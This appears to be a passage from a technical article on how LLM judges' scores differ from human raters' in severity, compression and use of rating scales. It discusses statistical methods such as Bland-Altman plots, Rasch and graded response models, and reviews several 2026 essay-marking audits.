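Of the three failure modes that Hong and colleagues list, scale misalignment comes closest to the sense used here. They define it as a failure of the judge's scores to fit human grading boundaries, which is a matter of cutoffs. However, their second list calls it "distributional misalignment", and their remedy adjusts the judge's distribution of scores to match the human one. The two names would describe the same problem for Judge C but not for Judge B, whose histogram already matches the panel's. Matching distributions alone would therefore leave every one of Judge B's scores unchanged. Judge B's steady preference for long answers also has no obvious place in the list. Hong and colleagues mention the bias towards wordy answers as a known problem, but the failure mode they call an unstable reading of the rubric poorly describes a judge that misreads it the same way every time.

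## Severity and compression: scoring the same work higher or lower than people do

A judge can tell good work from bad as well as a panel does and still score everything half a point lower, or squeeze its scores into the middle of the scale. A straight line describes both faults. Let $q$ be the quality of a piece of work in points on the panel's scale, and $m$ the average quality in the sample. The judge's expected score is then

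$$x = m + a + b\,(q-m)$$

The offset $a$ measures severity and is negative for a severe judge and positive for a lenient one. The slope $b$ measures compression. If it is below 1, the judge's scores for weak and strong work are too close together. Judge A, which gave each of eight answers 2 points plus half the panel's score, has $a=0.5$ and $b=0.5$.

When the slope isn't 1, the offset depends on the sample. Judge A scores half a point above the panel on answers that the panel scores 3 on average. On a stronger set, with a panel average of 4.5, it would score 0.25 points below the panel, and subtracting the half point measured earlier would widen that gap to 0.75.

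### The average difference

The obvious estimate of severity is the average difference between the judge's scores and the panel's, $\bar d$. Its 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, $n$ is the number of items and $t$ is about 2 in large samples. For Judge A the interval runs from −0.05 to 1.05, so eight answers are just too few to establish that it is lenient. Repeated runs of a judge on the same essay don't count as extra items here, because they share whatever is peculiar about that essay.

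With a thousand essays, almost any offset will be detectable, so the question is whether it is large enough to matter. In a medical example from Bland and Altman, two ways of measuring oxygen saturation differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70. The difference was real, but single readings from the two methods were close enough for doctors to use either one.

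An average difference near zero between model and human scores can also hide a serious fault. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. Kimi-K2.6 was only 0.01 points below the human scores on average, but like all the other models, it bunched its scores in the middle of the scale.

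### Plotting the difference

If a judge compresses, as Judge A does, a plot of the judge's score minus the human score against the average of the two slopes downwards. *Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) warns against putting the human score alone on the horizontal axis, even though it is the standard, because any error in the human score then affects both axes. When a rater happens to score an essay too high, its point moves to the right and down, so the plot slopes downwards even if the judge doesn't compress.

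If the judge's scores and the human scores are equally spread out and correlate at $r$, the correlation between the difference and the human score is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of judges that score essays, this comes to −0.5. Bland and Altman's example uses 200 blood pressure readings taken at the finger and the arm. The difference (finger minus arm) correlated at −0.14 with the arm reading, 0.44 with the finger reading and 0.17 with the average of the two.

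In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The models' errors correlated at about −0.8 with the human marks, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to compression. But if a model's marks had been as spread out as the human marks and correlated with them at 0.45, which is within the range they report, its errors would still have correlated with the human marks at −0.52.

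The plot against the average is much safer, but it can also mislead when one method is much noisier than the other, as is often the case when LLM judges are compared with people. Corsi and colleagues' models gave almost the same marks on repeated runs, while a single human marker is fairly noisy. Suppose a judge's scores equal the real quality exactly and the human scores have a reliability of 0.5. Error alone then makes the human scores more spread out, and the difference correlates at −0.45 with the average. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, a paper on clinical trials, recommends checking the two variances before drawing the plot, because unequal variances always produce a trend.

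A better check for an LLM judge is to compare its standard deviation with that of the human scores and estimate how much of the gap human error could explain. If the human scores have reliability $R$, a perfect judge's standard deviation is $\sqrt R$ times theirs. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the median model's standard deviation was 0.62 times the human one. Pairs of human raters on that dataset agree with a weighted kappa of 0.745, and using this as the reliability gives a ratio of 0.86 for a perfect judge. Human error therefore explains only part of the gap, and these models do use a narrower range than people.

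The ratios in Corsi and colleagues' study ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, depending on the model and the university. They had only one mark per assignment, but they cite earlier studies of comparable marking in which two markers correlated at 0.47 to 0.93. If agreement was similar here, a perfect judge would have a ratio of 0.69 to 0.96. The lowest ratios therefore indicate compression on any plausible assumption, but human error alone might explain the highest.

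### Regression

Another approach is to regress the human scores $y$ on the judge's scores $x$, fitting the line $y=\alpha+\beta x$. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, interprets a negative $\alpha$ as leniency and a $\beta$ well below 1 as compression towards the middle. For a judge with little random error, the second interpretation is backwards, because the line has to spread compressed scores back out, which makes $\beta$ greater than 1. Judge A compresses, and the line that recovers the panel's scores from its scores is $y=-4+2x$. The −4 is the predicted human score at a judge score of 0, which doesn't exist on the scale, so it doesn't measure Judge A's leniency.

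Regressing the judge's scores on the human ones instead gives a slope of 0.5 for Judge A, as one would want. However, both slopes depend on the correlation as well as on the spread:

$$\beta_{\text{human on judge}} = r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x},\qquad \beta_{\text{judge on human}} = r\,\frac{s_x}{s_y}$$

If the correlation $r$ is 0.5 and the judge's scores have 0.6 times the panel's spread, the slope is 0.83 for human scores regressed on judge scores and 0.30 for the reverse. If the two spreads are equal, both slopes are 0.5, although there is no compression. Corsi and colleagues found slopes of 0.25 to 0.30 for machine marks regressed on human marks, so a 10-point difference between two assignments shrank to 2.5 to 3 points on average. As they acknowledge, this reflects the imperfect correlation as well as the narrower spread. Regressing human scores on judge scores is the right way to predict a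 panel's scores, but the slope is a poor measure of compression.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Simple averages work when every rater scores every item. In many exams, however, each marker gets a different pile of essays, and a low average could mean either a harsh marker or a weak pile. The many-facet Rasch model estimates both together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* uses this version, for summaries scored from 1 to 5 on several dimensions:

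$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\lambda_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\lambda_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of moving from score $c$ to the next. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of severity multiplies the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores, rather than the lower, by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If the $\tau$ values are −3, −1, 1 and 3 and the other terms are zero, a summary's expected score is 3.0. A rater one logit more severe lowers it to 2.5.

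In this form the model gives all raters the same thresholds, so it has no parameter for compression. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale shows up only as a poor fit, unless the researcher gives each rater its own thresholds or slope.

Like the ordered logit, the model has no natural zero, so fitting it only to LLM scores can show whether one judge is harsher than another, but not whether either is harsher than people. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows how comparing LLMs only with each other can mislead. When LLMs assessed the risk posed by merchants, GPT-5.1 looked severe because it scored 0.33 points below the other LLM judges. But it scored only 0.01 points below 26 payment-industry experts, while the LLM judges as a group averaged 0.46 points above them.

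To compare LLMs with a human baseline, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted the model to human ratings of hateful comments. They then held the resulting values for the comments and survey questions fixed and estimated only the severities and thresholds of nine LLMs. All nine were less severe than the median human, which here means they flagged comments more readily, because a higher score indicates a more hateful comment. Across a larger group of 33 LLMs, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily ($r=0.52$).

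Giving each judge a single severity also assumes that the judge is equally harsh on everything. Sachdeva and Boudol tested this with an extra term for each combination of judge and survey question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The LLMs applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than their overall severity predicted, but were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. They were also quicker than predicted to flag comments about Muslims. Harshness that varies with the kind of work or the question asked is called differential severity. Compression is a special case in which harshness varies with the quality of the work.

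### An audit of twelve judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough severity study so far. Twelve models from four providers scored 2,377 essays three times each. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before he collected the data. The evidence for that order is his own timestamped record, since he uploaded the files to a public repository only afterwards. The study also covers halo and methods of correcting the scores.

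Of the essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The rubric awards up to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40, for a maximum of 1,000. Each essay has one set of human scores, which came from online correction services with no record of who gave them. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection of American school essays, with 350 from each of four sets. Two independent trained raters scored each ASAP essay, so these essays are better for comparing judges with people.

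On the Portuguese essays, the judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Their severity differed by as much as 219 points, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 189 points below it. Resampling whole essays gave a 95% interval of 212 to 226 points for this gap. The 219-point gap is about 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores, and more than one full step on each of the five criteria. Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model with the human scores as its zero. Because every judge scored every essay, the model could be checked against plain averages, which ranked the judges in the same order.

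Differences in the judges' severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in their scores, and their disagreements about particular essays accounted for another 14.3%. Random variation between runs accounted for only 7.8%, so averaging more runs would have done little to make the judges agree.

On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the scale, while the 11 judges' averages spread over 15 to 33% of it. (A twelfth judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before the English essays.) The range across 11 judges will usually be wider than the gap between two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'. People who have trained on a scale are a demanding benchmark for models that received only written instructions. Sunkavalli likens the judges to untrained human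 raters, but the audit included no untrained raters for comparison.

The table gives some of the judges' average differences from the human scores, as percentages of the scale. The English column averages the four essay sets.

| Judge | Correlation (Portuguese) | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +3.0% | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −2.3% | −11.6% |
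| Qwen3 32B | 0.49 | −5.5% | −16.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | −13.7% | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −14.7% | −17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −18.9% | −18.4% |

All 11 judges scored below the trained raters on every English set, including Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese. Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge in Portuguese but fairly average in English. Language, rubric, type of essay and human raters all differ between the two collections, so the audit can't show which of them is responsible for these differences in severity. But the rubric alone can have a large effect. When 11 judges gave a sample of the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 human standard deviations.

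### Reworded instructions and new versions

Sunkavalli also had the judges score some of the essays with a paraphrased rubric. He compared the judges' order of severity under the two wordings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of judges keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses. Tau was 0.89 in Portuguese, above his preregistered threshold of 0.8, but only 0.56 in English. With 11 judges and no ties, this means that about 3 of the 55 pairs swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 in English. The spread in severity was more stable. On the first English set, it was 33% of the scale with the original wording and 26% with the paraphrase. The finding that judges differ greatly in severity is therefore better supported than any claim about which English judge is the harshest.

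Other changes to the prompt can shift severity. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their survey questions and found that most models became less likely to flag comments, significantly so for the four least capable. GPT-OSS 120B was the most affected, and its odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by nearly half. Corsi and colleagues told three models, all of them already too harsh, not to bunch marks in the middle of the range. The instruction improved none of them, and two marked even lower than before.

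A new version of a model can score more harshly or leniently than the old one. All five version changes in Sunkavalli's audit shifted severity on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would allow. His test for chance randomly flips the signs of the essay-by-essay differences and compares each actual shift with the largest one this produces. In the table, a positive number means the newer version was more lenient. The English figures are the differences between the versions' averages over the four sets.

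| Version change | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +4.5% | no data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −13.3% | +3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −1.9% | −0.6% |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +12.5% | +10.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −7.1% | −2.0% |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups, its Portuguese essay scores would have fallen by 133 points out of 1,000, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, with no change in the writing. Its English scores would have risen slightly. The effect of an update on one kind of essay therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

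Weighted kappa changed detectably in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that severity would drift while agreement statistics stayed the same. Anyone tracking kappa would therefore have had some warning. Scoring the same essays with both versions is more efficient and shows the direction of the change. Twenty essays would have been enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%, while the smallest shift needed about a hundred. All the models ran on one hosted platform, so part of a shift could come from changes in how the platform ran them.

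### Measuring compression without being fooled

On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the fifth that humans rated lowest 62 points above the human scores, and the fifth that humans rated highest 216 points below them. Regression to the mean explains at least some of this apparently severe compression, because the essays were sorted by the same human scores that the judges were compared with.

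Suppose human scores on a five-point scale average 3 and have a reliability of 0.7. An essay that one rater scores 5 is probably good, but random error has probably raised its score a little. If quality and error are roughly normally distributed, the essay's expected quality is $3+0.7\times(5-3)=4.4$. A perfect judge would give such essays 4.4 on average, so it would seem 0.6 points too harsh on them and, by the same calculation, 0.6 points too generous on essays the rater scored 1.

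Sunkavalli's remedy was to sort the English essays by the first trained rater's score and measure the judges against the second trained rater's. The second rater's errors don't depend on the first's, so among the essays that the first rater scored 5, the second rater's scores also average 4.4. The table applies both methods to a perfect judge and to one that halves every essay's distance from 3.

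| | First rater gave 1 | First rater gave 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second rater's average | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Perfect judge's average | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Difference from first rater | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Difference from second rater | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Compressing judge's average | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Difference from first rater | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Difference from second rater | +0.7 | −0.7 |

With this method, compression still appeared on two of the four English sets. On set 1, all 11 judges grew harsher relative to the second rater as quality rose, by a median of 0.72 points on a scale that spans 5. On set 7, all 11 did the same, by a median of 3.28 points out of 12. Set 2 showed no compression. On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the judges instead grew more generous relative to the second rater as quality rose, by a median of 2.04 points out of 25.

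As a check, Sunkavalli ran the same calculation with the first rater in the judge's place. On the two sets with compression, this slope was positive, while the judges' slopes were negative. Regression to the mean should make the first rater's slope positive, because that rater's errors determined which essays counted as good. Human error therefore can't have produced the compression on those sets.

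The method removes the effect of the first rater's errors, but a judge that rewards somewhat different qualities from people will still look compressed. Suppose a judge's scores are as spread out as the real quality but correlate with it at only 0.7. On the essays that the first rater scored 5, the judge would average about 4.0, or 0.4 points below the second rater. The results for sets 1 and 7 could therefore be partly due to criterion misalignment. Misalignment can't explain the reversal on set 8, because a weak correlation only pushes the slope the other way. On those essays, the judges must have exaggerated the differences that the two raters agreed on.

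No other audit here uses a second rater in this way, but a rough correction for human error is possible for Rangel and Davalos's results. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. With a reliability of 0.745 and an average score of about 2.9, a perfect judge would have given them roughly 5.2 and 1.5. Human error explains perhaps two fifths of the gap between human and model scores at each end. The rest is compression, a difference in what the models reward, or both.

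Corsi and colleagues found even larger errors at the extremes. Marks were 11.6 points too high for work below 50 and 11.9 points too low for first-class work. These figures are too large by an unknown amount because they sorted the assignments by the human mark, and Sunkavalli's remedy can't be used without a second mark.

### Whether severity changes which judge looks best

If two judges differ by 200 points in severity, correcting for that difference might change which of them agrees better with people. An offset lowers weighted kappa, so a harsh judge could rank below a worse one just because nobody had adjusted its scores.

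Sunkavalli tested this by estimating each judge's offset on every criterion from half of the Portuguese essays and subtracting it from the judge's scores on the other half. He then ranked the judges by weighted kappa with and without the correction. The correction reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 in kappa. With that many comparisons, chance alone could produce a reversal of up to 0.107, so he reports a null result.

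That threshold of 0.107 is very high for these data. Before correction, the top five judges had kappas between 0.336 and 0.367, so no reshuffling among them could have come close to it. The result is good evidence against a large change in the ranking, but hardly any evidence about whether correcting for severity would change which judge comes first. Sunkavalli makes a similar point and adds that differences between neighbouring places in such rankings are mostly noise.

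### Other audits from 2026

The other audits of essay marking also mostly find that LLMs are severe, though less uniformly than in the English half of Sunkavalli's study. Corsi and colleagues' three models all marked too low at all three universities, by 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that models tended to score below people. On one dataset, some models were more than 1.5 points too low on a five-point scale, but on another, Llama 3.1 70B was within 0.05 points of the human average. In Rangel and Davalos's study, 12 of the 18 models were severe and the rest lenient, with offsets from −0.49 to +0.28 on the six-point scale. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 differed by 0.32 points. The direction of the offset therefore depends on the model and the task.

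Outside essay marking, LLM judges seem to be lenient at least as often as they are severe. Besides the merchant-risk study, *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five judges scored answers higher than a human expert did. Its rubric consists largely of faults to look for, so a judge that misses a fault gives a higher score. This could explain some of the contrast with essays, although nobody has tested it directly and the study compared the judges with only one expert.

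Two further studies support treating a judge's severity as separate from its capability and accuracy. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which compared judges with one another rather than with people, found that strictness did not follow capability, and that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale on classifying answers. Changing the model altered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average but leniency by 23.2 points. Since every combination was at least 92.7% accurate, the leniency figure can't be a difference in pass rates. It is presumably a difference in the share of a judge's mistakes that were too generous.

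Evidence of compression comes from fewer kinds of task. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical rating scales, notes that earlier reports of compression came almost entirely from language tasks such as summarisation and dialogue.

Most of these audits used models that have since been superseded. Rangel and Davalos also tried four proprietary models on 50 of their essays. The best, the newer Claude Fable 5.1, reached a weighted kappa of 0.748 with the human scores, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. If its scores were as spread out as the human ones, its offset could be at most 0.8 human standard deviations, even with a perfect correlation, compared with about 1.05 for Sonnet 4.6 on the Portuguese essays. But with so few essays, the interval for the kappa runs from 0.59 to 0.85, and a kappa of 0.59 would allow an offset as large as Sonnet 4.6's.

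## Category boundaries and the choice of rating scale

An offset and a slope describe only linear differences between a judge's scores and the panel's. But a judge can agree with people on which answers deserve a 2 or a 5 and still have a higher threshold for a 4. It can also leave parts of the scale unused, and its scores can change when researchers ask for them out of 10 or 100 instead of 5.

In the ordered logit, an answer's expected score is 1 plus the sum of its probabilities of passing each cutoff. Suppose the panel's cutoffs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a judge's are the same except that its boundary between 3 and 4 is at 2.5 instead of 1. For an answer of quality 1.75, halfway between the two boundaries, the judge's expected score is 0.36 points below the panel's. The gap is only 0.01 for a poor answer of quality −3 and 0.06 for an excellent one of quality 5. Someone who measured only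 the average difference would conclude that the judge is slightly severe, but adding that difference back would make its scores for weak answers too high.

Unused levels are easy to find. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, 12 judges scored pairs of responses from a dataset that labels one response in each pair as better. On a scale of 1 to 10, the better responses often scored above 8 and the worse ones only slightly lower. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the better response higher in 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% counting ties as correct, so it gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs. InternLM2.5 20B gave both the same score in 69%.

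### The graded response model

The ordered logit already gives each rater its own boundaries. Choi, Park and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version of it from educational testing, the graded response model. There it estimates a student's ability from graded answers to exam questions. Here the quality of a text takes the place of the student's ability, and different versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions:

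$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_p(\theta_j-c_{pk})}}$$

$\theta_j$ is the latent quality of text $j$, and $c_{pk}$ is the cutoff for a score of $k$ or higher under prompt $p$. The discrimination $d_p$ measures how sharply the scores respond to quality. One way to derive the formula is to assume that the judge makes an estimate equal to $\theta_j$ plus random error, with a spread proportional to $1/d_p$, and gives the score whose band contains that estimate.

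For example, suppose the cutoffs for reaching a 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A text of quality 0.5 is on the boundary between 3 and 4. With a discrimination of 2, it gets a 3 or a 4 with probability 0.38 each, a 5 with probability 0.12 and a score below 3 otherwise. With a discrimination of 4, the probabilities of a 3 and a 4 rise to 0.48 each.

### From prompt changes to a diagnosis

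Choi and colleagues make three altered copies of each prompt. One has typos in five words, one has up to three extra line breaks, and one has synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. Each judge scores every text with the original prompt and all three copies. They then fit the model separately for each judge and criterion. Each text has one $\theta_j$ shared by the four prompt versions, while the cutoffs and discrimination are separate for each version.

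Prompt consistency comes next. For each version, they take the texts that got the same score, compute the variance of their latent qualities, and average over the $|K_p|$ scores the judge actually used:

$$\bar V_p=\frac{1}{|K_p|-1}\sum_{k}\operatorname{Var}(\theta_j\mid Y_{pj}=k),\qquad C_V=\frac{\text{standard deviation of }\bar V_p}{\text{mean of }\bar V_p}$$

A $C_V$ below 0.1 counts as consistent. The measure doesn't compare the scores themselves, so if the typos made a judge score every text exactly one point lower, the groups of texts would stay the same and $C_V$ would be 0. But a single stray score can raise $C_V$ above 0.1. Suppose a judge uses three levels, each with a variance of 0.2, so that $\bar V_p$ is 0.3. If one of the four versions also produces a single score at a fourth level, the divisor grows from 2 to 3, $\bar V_p$ for that version falls to about 0.2, and $C_V$ becomes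 about 0.16.

Marginal reliability is the share of variance in latent quality that the ratings pin down:

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_j)+E[\sigma_j^2]}$$

$\hat\theta_j$ is the estimate for a text and $\sigma_j^2$ is the remaining uncertainty about it. Choi and colleagues require a $\rho$ of at least 0.7, but the number of levels limits how high $\rho$ can be. If latent quality is normally distributed, a perfectly consistent judge that uses all its levels equally often gets a $\rho$ of about 0.64 with two levels, 0.79 with three, 0.90 with five and 0.93 with seven. If there are only two levels and nine texts in ten get the higher one, $\rho$ drops to 0.34.

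This explains two of their findings. The least reliable criterion was the understandability of chatbot replies, a yes-or-no question, with reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. When they tried longer scales for three other qualities of the replies, average reliability across the seven judges rose from 0.80 with three levels to 0.93 with five, and stayed at 0.93 with seven. This experiment measured only each judge's own consistency, so the judges may not have judged any better on the longer scales. It also did not test the suggestion, in the study's plain-language summary, that adjusting the rating scale can bring a judge closer to people.

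Two measures compare the judges that pass both tests with human raters. The first, the discrimination breadth ratio, is the difference in median latent quality between the texts given a judge's highest score and those given its lowest, divided by the same difference for the human scores. The second, the Wasserstein distance $D_W$, is how far the judge's set of latent qualities would have to move on average to match the human raters' set.

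### Results for seven judges

The study evaluated seven judges, all old models by now, on 14 criteria for summaries, chatbot replies and other responses, and on six for generated images. Only about 15 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion passed both tests, none of them on images. No judge passed on more than six criteria, and Qwen3-30B passed on none. The table gives the results for the coherence of news summaries in the SummEval dataset.

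| Judge | $C_V$ | $\rho$ | Breadth ratio | $D_W$ | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.94 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.06 | 0.92 | 1.66 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.22 | 0.87 | 1.53 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
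| Llama 4 Scout | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini passed both tests, but Choi and colleagues compare all seven models with human raters. Llama 4 Maverick is the closest to them in that comparison, with a ratio near 1 and the smallest distance, but it also has the lowest correlation with the human scores.

The ratio was above 1 in 136 of the 140 combinations, and the distances ranged from 0.15 to 0.61. On images, the judges' ratings had close to zero correlation with people's, although the judges' marginal reliability was 0.80 or higher. Choi and colleagues conclude that the judges measure something different from people on images, but that on text they measure the same thing on a different scale, and that rescaling could partly correct this difference.

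The second half of that conclusion goes too far. It rests on plots in which a judge's latent quality rises steadily with the human score, but any judge with a reasonable positive correlation would produce such a plot. A judge that differed from people only in its scale would correlate with them about as well as the noise in the human scores allows. A correlation of 0.5 is low enough that the judge may also be rewarding different qualities than people do.

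The prompts could also have affected how the judges used the scale. As printed, the SummEval prompt gives a range of 1 to 3 in the instructions and 1 to 5 in the output format.

### Where a constant offset goes

According to Choi and colleagues, a ratio near 1 with a large $D_W$ indicates a judge that is systematically more lenient or strict than people. Their own model rules this out, because latent quality has no natural zero and they set one by giving it a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) in each judge's fit.

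Two judges could respond to quality identically, except that one demands one unit more for every score, so its cutoffs are −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 instead of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. In both fits the latent qualities centre on zero, so the difference in severity goes almost entirely into the cutoffs and $D_W$ is close to 0. (The prior on the cutoffs is also centred on zero, which shifts a little of the severity into the latent qualities, about 3% with 500 texts and 16 cutoffs.) Choi and colleagues advise against comparing cutoffs between judges that use different numbers of levels, so for such judges their method would miss almost all of the difference in severity.

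They don't explain how they estimated the human latent qualities. If they used the same prior, the argument also applies to people. If they didn't, the two sets of values have unrelated zero points, so the distance between them means even less.

Coarse scoring alone can produce a large $D_W$. If a perfectly consistent judge only sorted texts into a better and a worse half, and a panel's estimates followed the full normal curve, $D_W$ between them would be 0.48 even if they agreed completely about which texts were better.

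To measure severity, a model has to link the judge's scale to the panel's, as Sachdeva and Boudol's model did. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits one latent value per item across all its judges and gives each judge its own offset. Its judges choose between two answers, so the offset measures a leaning towards one position rather than harshness. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), in which language models filled in a questionnaire instead of grading, explicitly warns that positions from separate human and LLM fits are not linked.

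### What the breadth ratio measures

Choi and colleagues use two labels that are the wrong way round for their explanations. They call a judge with a ratio below 1 "hypersensitive" but say it fails to distinguish texts that people would rate differently, and they call a judge with a ratio above 1 "insensitive" but say it amplifies differences in quality.

Swapping them wouldn't help much, because the prior also fixes the spread of latent quality. The ratio then depends largely on how often a judge uses its highest and lowest scores. If a panel gives its top score to the best 20% of texts and its bottom score to the worst 20%, the medians of the two groups are 2.56 standard deviations apart. The table adds two judges that rank the texts exactly as the panel does.

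| | Share of texts with the highest and lowest scores used | Distance between medians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 20% each | 2.56 | |
| Judge that rarely gives a 1 or a 5 | 2% each | 4.65 | 1.8 |
| Judge that gives only 2, 3 and 4, equally often | 33% each | 1.93 | 0.8 |

Both judges seldom use the ends of the scale, and their ratios fall on opposite sides of 1. Neither detects a wider or narrower range of quality than the panel does. We would therefore expect ratios above 1 on nearly every criterion if these judges gave extreme scores less often than people did, which is a form of compression.

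Noise in the human scores could produce the same result. Uncertain estimates shrink towards zero, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\rho}$. If $\rho$ were 0.9 for the judge and 0.5 for the people, the judge's estimates would be 1.3 times as spread out even with no difference in perception.

The slides for the study's conference talk define the ratio differently, as the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of the judge's estimates divided by that of the human estimates. But they show the same values as the paper, including 4.40 for GPT-4o on one image criterion. Under the slides' definition and the same prior, a ratio that high would require a human $\rho$ of roughly 0.05, so the values probably come from the paper's definition.

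### The same items on three scales

Having people and models score the same items on different scales is a more direct test. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so the 0–5 scale was no coarser than the others. The students waited about a week or more before scoring the same items on another scale.

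The table gives the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement between the students' average score and the models' average score.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
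| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. It was lowest on the 0–10 scale overall and on five benchmarks, but on the sixth, MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale had the highest agreement. The study reports no confidence intervals, and 25 items is a very small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around MT-Bench's 0.570 runs from about 0.24 to 0.78. Comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise because the items are the same, but the MT-Bench result could easily be chance.

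These correlations are a poor guide to the size of the errors. On the 0–5 scale, the average gap between students and models was 10% of the range on both SummEval and STS-B, although the correlations were 0.582 and 0.905. The gap was smallest, at 8.5%, on MT-Bench, which had the lowest correlation. The correlations differ mostly because the items' scores are more widely spread in some datasets than in others.

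The advantage of 0–5 over 0–10 is better supported than its advantage over 0–100. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Agreement was higher on 0–5 than on 0–10 in all eight comparisons, but higher than on 0–100 in only five. Across these temperatures, Gemini's agreement on 0–100 ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a larger difference than that between the best and worst scales in the pooled results.

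However, all eight comparisons use the same human scores, so the weaker results on 0–10 may be due to the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. Agreement among the six women hardly changed, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. With six people in each group, one or two unusual raters could explain the difference between the men and the women, so it would be rash to attribute it to gender.

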